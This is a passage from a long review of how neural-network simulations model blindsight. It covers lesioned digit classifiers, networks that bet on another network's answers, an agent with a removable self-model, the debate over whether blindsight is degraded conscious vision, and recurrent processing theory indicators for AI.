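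The network's answers survive the lesion only under two conditions, which a damaged brain may not meet. First, the offsets must roughly balance. If they favoured "9" by more than the faint remaining signal could overcome, the network would call every digit a 9. Second, the stages after the lesion must add little noise. In this simulation all the noise is in the image, so the lesion shrinks the noise and the digit together and leaves their ratio unchanged. Nerve cells in later visual areas add their own noise, which could easily drown a signal at 1% of its normal strength.

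### The part played by training

These networks' confidence depends on their training data. Webb and colleagues showed this with pairs of equally difficult conditions. On a version of the task with all ten digits, networks were about 55% correct both at 27% contrast with a noise level of 1 and at 54% contrast with a noise level of 2, but their confidence was 0.05 higher in the second condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. People are also more confident when the signal is stronger, even if they are no more accurate, and psychologists have often taken this for a flaw in how people judge their own accuracy.

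The preference changed with the training images:

| Training images | Effect on confidence at equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise both vary | Slightly higher for strong, noisy images |
| Only contrast varies | Higher by 0.27, about five times as much |
| Only noise varies | Higher for faint, clean images |
| Contrast and noise rise together | No difference |

When contrast varies, high contrast is a good sign that an answer will be right, so a network trained to predict its own accuracy learns to rely on contrast. Webb and colleagues therefore see the preference as a sensible response to the training images. They also reduced the images to two dimensions and calculated the best possible confidence for each point. This calculation accounted for the networks' confidence better than two simple rules did.

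The lesion may lower confidence through the same learned association, because it makes the first layer's activity faint. That activity is also unlike anything in training. Low-contrast training images had a faint digit but strong noise, whereas the lesion makes both faint, so the networks could not learn which answers were likely to be correct in that state. Their confidence does seem to track accuracy less well on unfamiliar images, since meta-d′ for each kind of test image was generally highest in networks trained on that kind.

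Webb and colleagues varied the training to study the preference for strong signals, but they did not lesion the resulting networks. Lesioning them would be a good test of what causes the low confidence and low meta-d′. If the learned association causes the low confidence, a lesion should lower confidence less, or even raise it, in networks trained at a single contrast. If unfamiliar activity causes the low meta-d′, networks exposed to very faint first-layer activity during training should keep a higher meta-d′ after a lesion.

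### Adding noise to the first layer

Damage to the first layer can raise confidence instead of lowering it. In 2012, Rahnev and colleagues reported that weak magnetic stimulation of V1 made people less accurate but more confident. Webb and colleagues imitated the stimulation by adding random noise to the first layer's activity. Increasing the noise lowered d′ and raised confidence, as in the human experiment.

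The sign and size of the evidence again explain the result. Suppose an image supplies evidence of +1, and stimulation adds +2 or −2 with equal probability. The total is then +3 or −1, so half of the answers are wrong, but confidence is higher because the average distance from zero has risen from 1 to 2. Noise often flips the sign of the evidence and increases its size, whereas the lesion reduces its size and mostly preserves the sign.

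The same network reproduces both human effects, which counts in its favour because Webb and colleagues did not train it to produce either. However, its first layer is only loosely equivalent to V1. It has no separate regions for different parts of the cortex, and it receives the image directly rather than through a retina and thalamus.

### A blindsight-like pattern without recurrence

The network is entirely feedforward. Each layer has its own weights, so it is not an unrolled recurrent network either. Webb and colleagues list recurrence and top-down feedback among the features their model lacks.

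A gap between d′ and meta-d′ can therefore appear in a system without recurrence. Recurrent processing theory can explain blindsight by the loss of recurrence with V1. The simulation provides an alternative explanation, in which later stages receive a signal too weak for the way they learned to compute confidence. A patient's accurate guesses and poor confidence are consistent with both explanations.

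Both explanations may be partly right, since destroying V1 removes the main input to later areas as well as their feedback connections. To separate these effects, researchers could build a recurrent network and compare cutting only the connections that return to the first stage with scaling down that stage's output. If cutting the feedback also reduced meta-d′ more than d′, loss of recurrence would be a possible cause of the pattern.

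### Routes that bypass V1

The 1% of activity that survives the lesion stands in for the routes that bypass V1, but it comes from the same filters as before and enters the second layer in the usual way. The network has no other path, so after a complete lesion it would respond identically to every image. *Visual Search and Line Bisection in Hemianopia*, which earlier modeled how people missing half their visual field look around a scene, used a complete lesion in one hemisphere, setting the activity of every V1 neuron there to zero, because its aim was to study blindness and compensation for it, not residual vision.

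In the brain, the surviving signals arrive by several routes and carry different information. *Functional Neuroanatomy of Blindsight Revealed by Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-analysis* (Celeghin, Bagnis and colleagues, 2018) combined 23 brain-imaging studies of blindsight. It found 14 regions that were reliably active when patients responded to stimuli in the blind field, including the superior colliculus, the pulvinar, the amygdala and several areas of visual cortex beyond V1. It suggests that blindsight is a collection of different abilities that depend on different routes. However, imaging doesn't show which of the active regions a patient needs for blindsight.

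Experiments that switch a region off are more direct. *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes monkeys with V1 lesions that could still locate high-contrast targets in the affected part of the visual field. When experimenters temporarily inactivated the LGN, the relay in the thalamus, the monkeys lost this ability and their later visual areas stopped responding. The age at which damage occurs may also matter. According to *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight*, studies of people suggest that the colliculus is critical for motion blindsight after damage at birth or in early childhood, and that the LGN is critical when blindness begins in adulthood. The simulated lesion takes effect at once in a network that cannot reorganise, so it leaves out whatever a brain gains from years of rewiring.

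Méndez, Celeghin and colleagues (2022), in Marco Tamietto's group at the University of Turin, modelled one of these routes directly in *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus*. Their network has no visual cortex. Its first stage imitates three types of cell that carry signals out of the retina. Most of its input comes from the two types that reach the colliculus in large numbers, and these are poor at fine detail. Three further stages represent the upper layers of the colliculus, and each also picks out the most conspicuous parts of the image.

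Méndez and colleagues trained the network on about 20,700 photographs of happy, sad and neutral faces. It classified 71% of new faces correctly, compared with 33% by guessing, and they describe this as matching patients with V1 damage, who score about 70%. But the patients usually chose between two expressions, so they would have scored 50% by guessing. Someone who recognised 40% of the faces and guessed the rest would score 70% with two options. To score 71% with three options, they would have to recognise about 57%, so the network did better than the patients. On a second, standard set of photographs, however, it recognised 99% of the happy faces but only 24% of the sad ones.

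The collicular network's limits resemble those of patients more closely. Méndez and colleagues showed it striped patterns, which it had never seen in training. It could distinguish two patterns only if their stripes differed in angle by at least 9° to 12°. Blindsight patients need a difference of about 10° in the blind field and only 2° to 3° in the sighted field. AlexNet and VGG19, ordinary image networks that the researchers used as models of vision through V1, responded differently to stripes only 3° apart. Removing the fine detail from faces hardly affected the collicular network's accuracy (68%), but removing the coarse structure lowered it to near chance (35%).

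These limits are partly built in, because the researchers gave the network coarse retinal input. They still show that the scaled-down lesion leaves out a real bypass route's bias towards coarse features, since multiplying activity by 0.01 weakens fine and coarse features equally.

Recordings have since given some support to the idea that the colliculus can tell expressions apart. In *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found two largely separate groups of collicular neurons that respond to expressions. One responds quickly and prefers threatening faces, and the other responds later and prefers fearful faces. The quick responses fit the model better, since the late ones could depend on signals from the cortex.

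The collicular network has no confidence output, and Méndez and colleagues did not lesion it. It models what blindsight patients can do, while Webb and colleagues' network models how poorly the patients' confidence tracks their performance. A closer simulation would combine the two networks, with a main path and a weaker collicular path both feeding the later stages. The experimenter would then remove the main path and measure d′ and meta-d′. Tamietto's group seems to be moving in this direction. CORDIS's *How a mysterious second sight reveals the brain's inner workings*, a European Commission report on the group's project, says that the models will let researchers study such structures both alone and together with other parts of the brain.

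### Is blindsight unconscious vision or cautious reporting?

Even a perfect simulation of blindsight would not settle whether blindsight is unconscious vision or degraded conscious vision. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, the philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) argues that patients consciously see the stimuli in their blind field, but so poorly and so strangely that they do not report seeing them. He bases much of the argument on signal detection theory.

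Suppose a patient's visual system produces a single number on each trial. The number averages 0 when the screen is blank and 1 when it shows a target, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so d′ is 1. The patient is cautious and says "seen" only if the number is above 2.5.

A target passes this line only if it produces a number at least 1.5 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 7% of the time. The patient therefore denies seeing about 93% of the targets. If half the trials contain a target, the patient answers correctly on about 53% of all trials, little better than guessing.

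Now the experimenter shows a blank screen and a target one after the other, in random order, and the patient has to say which came first. The line at 2.5 no longer matters, because the patient can choose the larger number. The difference between the two numbers averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Zero is 1/1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations below that average, so the target gives the larger number on about 76% of trials. The patient looks almost blind in the first test and quite capable in the second, although their vision is the same in both.

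The line in this example is 2 units above the neutral point of 0.5, which is halfway between the two averages. Phillips cites measurements by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey in which GY, the patient described earlier, was about this cautious. His criterion was about 2 units above neutral when he answered yes or no, but close to neutral when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, this difference in caution accounted for the whole gap between his results on the two tests.

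Choosing between two intervals should give a sensitivity √2 times as high as answering yes or no, because the observer has two samples to compare. For stationary stimuli, GY's advantage was larger than that, which suggested that some information was available for guessing but not for detection. Phillips prefers an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later proposed, in which GY's criterion for stationary stimuli shifts from trial to trial. Shifting the criterion between 1.5 and 3.5, for example, makes yes-or-no answers less consistent, so the usual calculation underestimates sensitivity in that task but not in the two-interval test.

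Patients can do equally well in the blind and sighted fields yet report awareness only in the sighted one. Phillips also denies that this shows blindsight is unconscious, because people can do a task equally well using different experiences. A colour-blind driver, for example, can tell "stop" from "go" by the position of the light. A masking experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006) may be another example. People identified a target equally well at SOAs of 33 and 104 ms, but they reported seeing it less often at 33 ms. Later work showed that the target and mask blend into one shape at 33 ms and look like separate objects at 104 ms. At 33 ms, people may have been conscious of the blend but said "not seen" because the target didn't look like a separate object.

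### The reply to Phillips

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, who is also one of Webb's co-authors, say they think caution in reporting awareness cannot fully explain blindsight. They rely particularly on an experiment in which GY was shown weaker stimuli in his sighted field so that he did equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field. He also bet money on his answers and made large bets equally often in both fields, but his bets in the blind field predicted less reliably whether he was right.

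This is good evidence against general caution, since a cautious person should bet less. GY apparently knew that he was doing well overall but could not tell which answers were right. He had not learned to tell despite years of living with the condition and taking part in experiments, although people do learn to use other strange kinds of sensory input. However, the result comes from a single patient, who also has a small lesion in the parietal cortex with unknown effects.

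Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion always reflects how someone chooses to answer. They propose that the visual system has its own perceptual criterion, and that activity below it produces no experience. This would explain why people do not see a faint elephant every time neurons that respond to elephants fire without one present. If damage weakens the signals from V1 but the perceptual criterion stays the same, the signals from most targets will fall below it. The patient will then seem cautious, but will be accurately reporting that they saw nothing.

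In the worked example, the line at 2.5 could be either kind of criterion. Phillips would say that a target producing a value of 2 is faintly visible but the patient doesn't call it seen, while Michel and Lau would say it is invisible. The patient reports 7% of targets and chooses correctly 76% of the time on either view, so we can't tell from these scores which view is right.

GY's unstable criterion for stationary stimuli is harder for Phillips to explain. Michel and Lau suggest that people normally use what they experience to keep their answers consistent, and that GY cannot do this for stimuli he does not see. That would also explain why his criterion was stable for moving stimuli, which he sometimes reported being aware of. Phillips could say that GY has had more practice with motion, but Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence that he has.

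Michel and Lau make a strong case that caution in answering does not fully explain blindsight. They do not show that the patients experience nothing, which they accept is difficult to establish. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that improved measurements will not end this dispute unless researchers agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

### What the simulation inherits

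Webb and colleagues' lesion closely matches Michel and Lau's description of weakened signals and an unchanged criterion. The first layer's activity drops to 1%, but the later layers still process it as they learned to when it was a hundred times stronger. Nothing in the network corresponds to a decision to answer cautiously. The lesion therefore illustrates how damage alone could lower confidence, but it can't show that this happened to GY.

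The loss of meta-d′ shows that the lesioned network is not merely cautious. If it were, its confidence would be low but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This reasoning is less decisive for patients, because an unstable criterion could also lower their meta-d′.

The network also matches some patients better than others. Its low confidence resembles that of patients who call all their answers guesses. GY bet as freely in his blind field as in his sighted one, so the network resembles him only in how poorly its confidence tracks its accuracy. The network is a model of poor conscious vision with unreliable confidence if Phillips is right about the patients, and of vision without awareness if Michel and Lau are right. Its d′ and meta-d′ can't be used to decide between these views because they would be the same under both.

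*Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) lists the gap between two-interval and yes-or-no detection as one of the two main signatures of blindsight, but this gap has not been tested in the network. Every image in Webb and colleagues' simulation contained a digit, so the network only had to identify the digit, not detect whether one was present. Adding blank images would make both detection tests possible. The network's criterion would be the same on every trial, so if the lesioned network still did better in the two-interval test than the √2 rule allows, an unstable criterion could not be the reason. Researchers could then search the network's layers for the actual cause.

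## Removing the part of a network that produces confidence

In the network that Webb and colleagues damaged, the answer and the confidence came from the same units, so weakening the first layer affected both. Other researchers have built models in which one network does the task and a second rates confidence in its answers. An experimenter can disturb or remove the second network while the rest of the model keeps working. This design follows higher-order theories of consciousness.

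### Betting on an answer

*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) presents an early model of this kind. The model simulates experiments that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey published in 2007, including one with the blindsight patient GY. GY had to say where a stimulus had appeared and then bet high or low on being right. Someone who can tell when they are right earns the most by betting high after right answers and low after wrong ones. With weak stimuli in his blind field, GY was right on 74% of trials but bet high on only 18%. With stronger stimuli, he was right on 90% and bet high on 74%. Persaud and colleagues took the poor betting as evidence that GY was not aware of the knowledge behind his answers.

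*Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* soon disputed the claim that bets measure awareness directly, because a bet depends on what people know about their own decision, which may differ from what they experience. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) objected to the statistical test that Persaud and colleagues used, because it makes no allowance for bets that are only partly independent of accuracy.

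### One network bets on another

Pasquali and colleagues' first-order network has three layers and is purely feedforward. Each input unit stands for a position, and a stimulus is a burst of activity in one unit. The network learns to reproduce its input at its output, and the most active output unit counts as its answer.

The second-order network starts with a comparator, which subtracts each of the first network's outputs from the matching input. In *Tutorial 1*, a teaching version of the model by Fleming, Dumas and colleagues, an input of 0.6 and an output of 0.7 give a difference of −0.1. A weighted sum of these differences drives two more units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Pasquali and colleagues trained the second-order network to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong. Its bets therefore depend on the first network's error, whereas in most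 signal detection models the answer and the confidence come from the same evidence.

They trained 15 such pairs of networks, then tested them on the training patterns and on noisier versions, which stood for GY's weak stimuli. They decided against cutting the connections between the two networks because "this would obviously result in a dissociation", and because blindsight usually follows damage to V1.

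The table compares the networks with GY. The last two columns follow from the percentages that Pasquali and colleagues report.

| | Right answers | High bets | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, weak stimuli | 74% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, weak stimuli | 78.5% | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| GY, strong stimuli | 90% | 74% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, strong stimuli | 80% | 55% | 63% | 23% |

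Pasquali and colleagues describe the fit as close. Noise hardly changed the networks' accuracy, but it lowered the share of advantageous bets (high after a right answer or low after a wrong one) from 66% to 48.5%, which they call chance level. GY's share was 80% with strong stimuli and 32% with weak ones.

The last two columns, though, show a large difference between GY and the networks. With weak stimuli, GY was no more likely to bet high when he was right than when he was wrong, while the networks were still four times as likely. If high bets after right answers count as hits and high bets after wrong answers as false alarms, the networks' bets have a d′ of about 1.1 for strong stimuli and 1.0 for weak ones. The noise mostly raised their threshold for betting high, and Phillips gives the same kind of explanation for blindsight patients. The simulation is therefore a poor example of performance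 without insight.

The teaching version suggests why this happens. Its patterns have 100 units, and the noisy condition adds at most about 0.02 to each. A stimulus can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the stimulated unit usually remains the most active and the answer is still correct. But the comparator passes on the differences at all 100 units, and the noise in them adds up to about 1.1, more than twice the strength of an average stimulus. This total is nearly the same on every trial. If the first network doesn't copy the noise to its output, and the betting weights are similar for all positions, the noise shifts every bet by about the same amount, as a change of criterion would.

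### A newer version of the task

Juan David Vargas and colleagues, including Pasquali and Cleeremans, rebuilt the blindsight task for a paper in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and understanding other minds. They used 400 patterns. Half contained only faint noise, with values between 0 and 0.02, and the other half also had one unit with a value between 0 and 1. They trained the networks on clear patterns, then tested them on clear patterns, patterns with slightly more noise, and patterns with a weaker stimulus, a condition they called "low vision".

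Vargas and colleagues tested whether a second-order network makes the first one better at its task. They also tried a cascade, in which activity builds up gradually over 50 steps instead of reaching its final value at once. Without either addition, accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.01 for guessing among 100 positions. Adding only the second network raised it to 0.96, which was not a significant gain across 450 training runs. Accuracy with the cascade was 0.97, with or without the second network, so they attribute most of the improvement to the cascade. They report one accuracy for each version of the model, not one for each noise condition, and no betting scores for this task. Their results therefore don't show whether the new networks reproduce the gap between answers and bets that made the original a model of blindsight.

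Two of the same researchers, Vargas and Guillaume Dumas, helped write the teaching version. Its code gives the second network a different goal from the 2010 one: the correct bet is high whenever the stimulus has at least half its maximum strength, whether or not the first network's answer is right. A network trained this way learns to recognise strong stimuli, and its bets will still track accuracy to some extent because strong stimuli are easier to locate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the general point that first-order evidence alone can make confidence correlate with accuracy, so good betting does not prove that a system represents its own states.

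### An agent with a removable self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, made the kind of cut to a network that Pasquali and colleagues had avoided. The study used a software agent that moves around a small grid world. The agent sees a 7 × 7 grid of squares, with three numbers giving each square's object, colour and state. A three-layer convolutional encoder processes this view, and a recurrent unit combines the result with a memory of earlier steps. The agent then stores information in a workspace of four memory slots, modelled on global workspace theory.

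A trial of the betting task goes as follows:

1. The agent enters a zone where one of two cues appears briefly, more or less obscured by noise.
2. It moves to one of two other zones to indicate which cue it was.
3. On half the trials, a signal then asks for a confidence between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Anything else counts as opting out and scores nothing.

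An agent that is right with probability p gains an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per bet, so betting gains points on average whenever p is above 0.5.

Confidence comes from a separate module, the self-model, which gets no direct input from the grid. It receives 89 numbers: the activity of the recurrent unit, a summary of the workspace, the agent's scores for its seven possible actions, and two measures of uncertainty. Phua trained the agents to copy a program that always made the right move, and trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's answer would be right. Like Webb and colleagues' network, the agents learned confidence from labels that marked each answer as right or wrong, not from winning and losing bets.

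Phua measured the result with the type-2 AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve for judgments about one's own answers rather than about the stimulus (type 1). The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

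Suppose an agent gives three right answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the type-2 AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If all five answers had the same confidence, every pair would be a tie and the result would be 0.5, which means no insight. Unlike meta-d′, type-2 AUROC doesn't correct for how well the agent does the task, so it is safest for comparing conditions with similar accuracy.

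Phua tested 20 trained agents twice, once intact and once with zeros in place of the self-model's output:

| | Self-model intact | Self-model replaced by zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when accuracy is higher | Nearly constant at 0.54 |

### Why the lesion had to work

Phua calls this pattern a synthetic analogue of blindsight, but both parts of it follow from how the network is wired. The confidence output takes input only from the self-model. If the self-model supplies the same zeros on every trial, only the output's own fixed offsets determine confidence, so it cannot vary. Every pair of answers then has equal confidence, and the type-2 AUROC must be exactly 0.50, as it was in all 20 agents.

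The agent's action is computed directly from the workspace, without the self-model, so the zeros can't affect it. Phua chose this arrangement here so that the lesion would leave performance intact. In a later experiment in the same paper, the standard agent's action is computed from the self-model instead, so the same lesion would probably have ruined that agent's performance along with its confidence.

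Phua also calls the result a double dissociation, which normally requires a second lesion that impairs the task and spares confidence. The closest candidate is a control in which Phua emptied the workspace and left the self-model in place, but the type-2 AUROC fell to 0.49 there too.

This control shows that the self-model depends on the workspace for useful information. Without the workspace, the agents' confidence no longer carried any information about whether they were right. They still bet most of the time, but they opted out somewhat more often, on 13.6% of occasions compared with 4.4% when intact. Phua had wondered whether they would instead become overconfident.

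In another control, Phua replaced the self-model's output with noise or shuffled values instead of zeros, and the type-2 AUROC again fell to about 0.50. The confidence output therefore did not fail only because zeros were an unusual input. The control adds little else, since values unrelated to the current trial could not have predicted whether the answer was right.

Analyzing what the intact self-model had learned was more informative. It had 89 inputs, but its activity varied along only about two dimensions. That activity still predicted correct answers better than a standard statistical summary of the same size. The wiring did not guarantee this result; the self-model had learned to pick out what matters for confidence, not just what varies most.

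None of this shows that good confidence requires a self-model, which is what Phua's reading of higher-order theory predicts. Webb and colleagues' intact network had informative confidence without a separate monitor. A direct test would be to give Phua's agent a second confidence output, trained in the same way but reading straight from the workspace. If that output did equally well, the self-model would be necessary only because Phua had provided no other path from the workspace to the confidence output.

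### Comparison with GY

The lesion also removes more than GY had lost. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review the 2011 experiment, discussed earlier, that matched GY's performance in his two visual fields. He was right on 76% of trials in the sighted field and 79% in the blind field. After each answer, he could bet money on it or on a coin flip, and he bet on his answer in 66% of trials in the sighted field and 69% in the blind field. The correlation between betting on an answer and being right was 0.52 in the sighted field and 0.30 in the blind field.

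With only two possible bets, those correlations correspond to type-2 AUROCs of roughly 0.79 and 0.67. GY's confidence was less informative in the blind field but still well above the 0.50 of the lesioned agents. Adding moderate noise to the self-model's output might match his results better than silencing it.

The lesioned agents do resemble GY in how freely they bet. Their constant confidence of 0.54 is just above the threshold of 0.5, so they should bet on almost every trial. GY also bet often in 2011, although he had bet high on only 18% of trials with weak stimuli in 2007. The stimuli differed between the experiments, and the alternative to a high bet changed from a small bet in 2007 to a coin flip in 2011. Someone who believes they are right slightly more often than not has good reason to prefer their own answer to a coin flip. How often a patient or an agent bets therefore depends partly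 on the terms of the bet, which is a reason to look at how well the bets separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Masking in the workspace

Phua also tested a form of backward masking in an agent with a workspace but no self-model. Distracting stimuli, or masks, followed a cue, and Phua measured how long a trace of the cue survived in the workspace. The trace started equally strong (about 0.78 on Phua's scale) whether the workspace had four slots or two. It lasted through four masks with four slots but was gone by the second mask with two.

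This result also comes from the design. Each new item goes into the first empty slot or, if all the slots are full, overwrites the item in the first one. With two slots, the cue takes the first, the first mask takes the second, and the second mask replaces the cue. Phua compares this with human masking, in which a mask shortens the time a target is available for report. But the workspace loses the cue because it runs out of room, whereas a single mask is enough to hide a target from a person who has seen nothing else.

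Phua says that the agents "are not conscious" and calls them reference implementations of the theories. The paper makes claims about access consciousness, which is the availability of information for report and action, and not about subjective experience. Pasquali and colleagues also say that none of their networks are conscious, which they call obvious.

### Flat confidence without a lesion

An undamaged agent's confidence can be just as uninformative. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Ying Xie (2026; not the Xie of the EEG study described earlier) trained agents to find food and avoid predators in a simple simulated world. The agents had several self-monitoring modules, one of which produced a confidence value. In one agent examined in detail, confidence averaged 0.47 over 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Across all 20 agents, the standard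 deviation never exceeded 0.006.

The most likely reason is that the training gave the confidence output no signal about when the agent had made a good decision. The module learned to predict the agent's next internal state, which trained its measure of surprise but not its confidence. The agents did not need the confidence value either, since their choice of actions hardly changed when Xie altered it by 0.5, half its possible range. Xie argues that the agents learned to ignore the modules' outputs because these were only a less accurate copy of information already in the agents' own activity.

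Xie then let the modules influence decisions, for example by making the agents explore more when confidence was low. In a changing environment, these agents ate 1.08 items of food per death, compared with 0.90 for the first design (p = 0.06). Agents without self-monitoring ate 1.03 per death, and slightly larger agents without it ate 1.18. The redesign may have stopped the modules from harming performance, but there is no good evidence that self-monitoring helped.

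In both Phua's lesioned agents and Xie's intact ones, confidence stays near the middle of its range whatever happens. A flat confidence signal is therefore not enough to identify a counterpart of blindsight. The experimenter also has to show that confidence was informative before the lesion, which Phua did, and that the lesion spared an ability the agent really had.

### Which theory these lesions model

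These studies implement a higher-order account of blindsight, in which a system can keep using visual information after losing the ability to judge how well it is doing so. However, Phua's version puts the damage in an odd place. Kozuch summarises higher-order theory as the view that visual consciousness occurs when the prefrontal cortex re-represents visual states. The counterpart of Phua's self-model would then be in the prefrontal cortex, but people with blindsight have lost V1. Pasquali and colleagues' noisy input and Webb and colleagues' lesion to the first layer are closer to the actual injury. In both models, the monitoring part is intact but receives signals unlike those it learned to judge.

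None of these lesions tests recurrent processing theory. Pasquali and colleagues' networks have no loops to remove, and the lesion in Phua's agents leaves their recurrent unit running as before. Supporters of recurrent processing theory and of higher-order theory would both expect the agent's confidence to collapse, because the confidence output has lost its only input. They would disagree about a person in the same state. If the loops in that person's visual cortex were intact, Lamme would say that the person still saw the stimulus and had lost only the ability to judge or report it.

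Confidence isn't a valid proxy for recurrence in such models either. Xie's agents have many recurrent connections but produce useless confidence estimates, and Webb and colleagues' intact network produces good estimates without any recurrence.

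## Does recurrence in a network satisfy recurrent processing theory?

A network's accuracy and confidence don't show whether it has loops, so anyone applying recurrent processing theory to it has to examine its internal workings. It is less clear what to look for, because several readings of the theory agree about people but disagree about machines. On some readings, an ordinary recurrent network already has what consciousness requires, while on others no network running on a standard computer could have it.

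### Two indicators

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned the theory into two properties that researchers can check for. The 19 authors, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, assume as a working hypothesis that consciousness depends only on carrying out the right computations. They derive "indicator properties" from several theories, and regard a system with more of these properties as a better candidate for consciousness. Recurrent processing theory supplies two:

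- RPT-1: the system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence.
- RPT-2: what those modules produce is an organised and integrated representation of what the system perceives.

Input modules are the parts of a system that process sensory input, such as the layers of an image network. A network has algorithmic recurrence if it applies the same operation repeatedly to its own earlier results. It has implementational recurrence if a single physical unit, like a neuron, receives signals influenced by its own earlier output. An ordinary computer has no separate component for each unit of a network. It runs a recurrent network in the same way as a deep feedforward network whose layers share weights, so both have only algorithmic recurrence.

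Butlin and colleagues chose the algorithmic version because the other version would require hardware quite unlike that of current AI. They report that Lamme suggested, in personal communication, that the theory could also be read in this weaker, algorithmic way.

RPT-2 requires the system to produce a representation of a coherent scene, with figures separated from their background and objects in spatial relation to one another. On one reading of the theory, using algorithmic recurrence to produce such a representation is enough for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues think that a system without RPT-1 is a significantly worse candidate for consciousness, but that having it may not make consciousness much more likely. A follow-up paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps the general method of using indicators to judge how likely a system is to be conscious.

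RPT-1 is easy to satisfy, and many networks did so long before 2023, but RPT-2 is harder. Butlin and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks trained to classify objects respond more to local shapes and textures than to overall shape, and tend to be insensitive to how an object's parts relate. They consider PredNet and MONet more promising. PredNet learns to predict the next frame of a video, which seems to require some representation of the objects in the scene and where they are. MONet picks out objects one at a time and reconstructs each of them. Butlin and colleagues did not consider any system of the time a strong candidate for consciousness.

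Language models show how little RPT-1 requires. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) lists the lack of recurrent processing among the objections to consciousness in such models, which were then almost all feedforward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the forward pass of a transformer, the standard design for language models, is not recurrent. But *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes "looped" transformers that run their activity through the same layers several times, including a family called Ouro with up to 2.6 billion weights. Reusing a layer is a form of weight sharing, so these models have algorithmic recurrence. Looping is appealing partly because it gets more reasoning out of fewer weights, and few people would think that using fewer weights determines whether a model is conscious.

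### The visual functions that go with conscious seeing

RPT-2 comes from Lamme's work on which visual functions continue when people do not see a stimulus. Lamme compares four conditions: stimuli that are fully invisible, subjectively invisible, unattended but otherwise visible, and both visible and attended. In all four, the brain extracts features such as orientation and colour and assigns objects to categories. Perceptual organisation, which groups distant features into objects and separates figure from ground, occurs only in the unattended but otherwise visible condition and the visible and attended one. Attention adds memory, decision and report, but no further visual functions. Lamme therefore concludes that conscious vision begins with perceptual organisation.

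Perceptual inference, in which the visual system works out something that is not in the image, such as the edges of a Kanizsa triangle, lies between these functions. The evidence is mixed. Lamme cites some experiments in which the illusion survived when the figure was invisible and others in which it did not. Blindsight patients report the illusion even when one of the notched discs lies in the blind field.

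Categorisation is on the unconscious side of this division, which limits what most of the network studies can show, because the experimenters usually scored the networks on whether they chose the right category. Lamme points out that a cell signalling "face" is far from the experience of seeing a face, which combines the category with the face's colour, shape, depth and motion. By this account, a network that labels a photograph "dog" has done something a human brain can do unconsciously, and labelling more photographs correctly would bring it no closer to conscious vision.

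However, masks made people worse at naming objects on busy backgrounds, perhaps because they first had to separate the object from its surroundings. Accuracy on such pictures may therefore be an indirect measure of perceptual organisation. But Seijdel and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks can also represent an object separately from its background, so a network might partly satisfy RPT-2 without satisfying RPT-1. Butlin and colleagues describe the two indicators as largely independent.

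PredNet is a harder case because some of its units respond to the illusory contours of Kanizsa figures. In 2021, Pang and colleagues found evidence that a feedforward convolutional network became sensitive to the illusion after they added feedback connections. Butlin and colleagues discount these results because they take Lamme to hold that the illusion requires only inference. Lamme is less definite, since he also lists the integration behind the illusion among the functions that probably accompany conscious seeing. His texture-defined square would be a better test, because people see the square only by grouping line segments that slant the same way.

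### Lateral loops, top-down loops and residual layers

Whether a network has algorithmic recurrence depends on whether it reuses its weights. Applied to some of the networks described earlier, this test gives the following results:

| Network | Algorithmic recurrence | Loops from later to earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | No | No |
| The 152-layer network of Rajaei and colleagues | No, because each block has its own weights | No |
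| A residual network whose blocks share weights | Yes | No |
| BLresnet34 | Yes | No |
| BLT | Yes | Yes |

Deep residual networks therefore do not satisfy RPT-1, even when researchers use them to stand in for recurrence. Rajaei and colleagues defended calling their network recurrent by arguing that sharing the weights would hardly change its accuracy. That may justify using it as a model of human performance, but the network still lacks the property that RPT-1 describes.

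The test also has an oddly sharp cutoff. Suppose three layers each multiply their input by 0.5. They share a weight, so the network has algorithmic recurrence. If the second layer multiplied by 0.499 instead, the network would lose this property, although its output would be almost the same. A looser test would have to specify how similar the layers must be, and the human evidence provides no basis for choosing that threshold.

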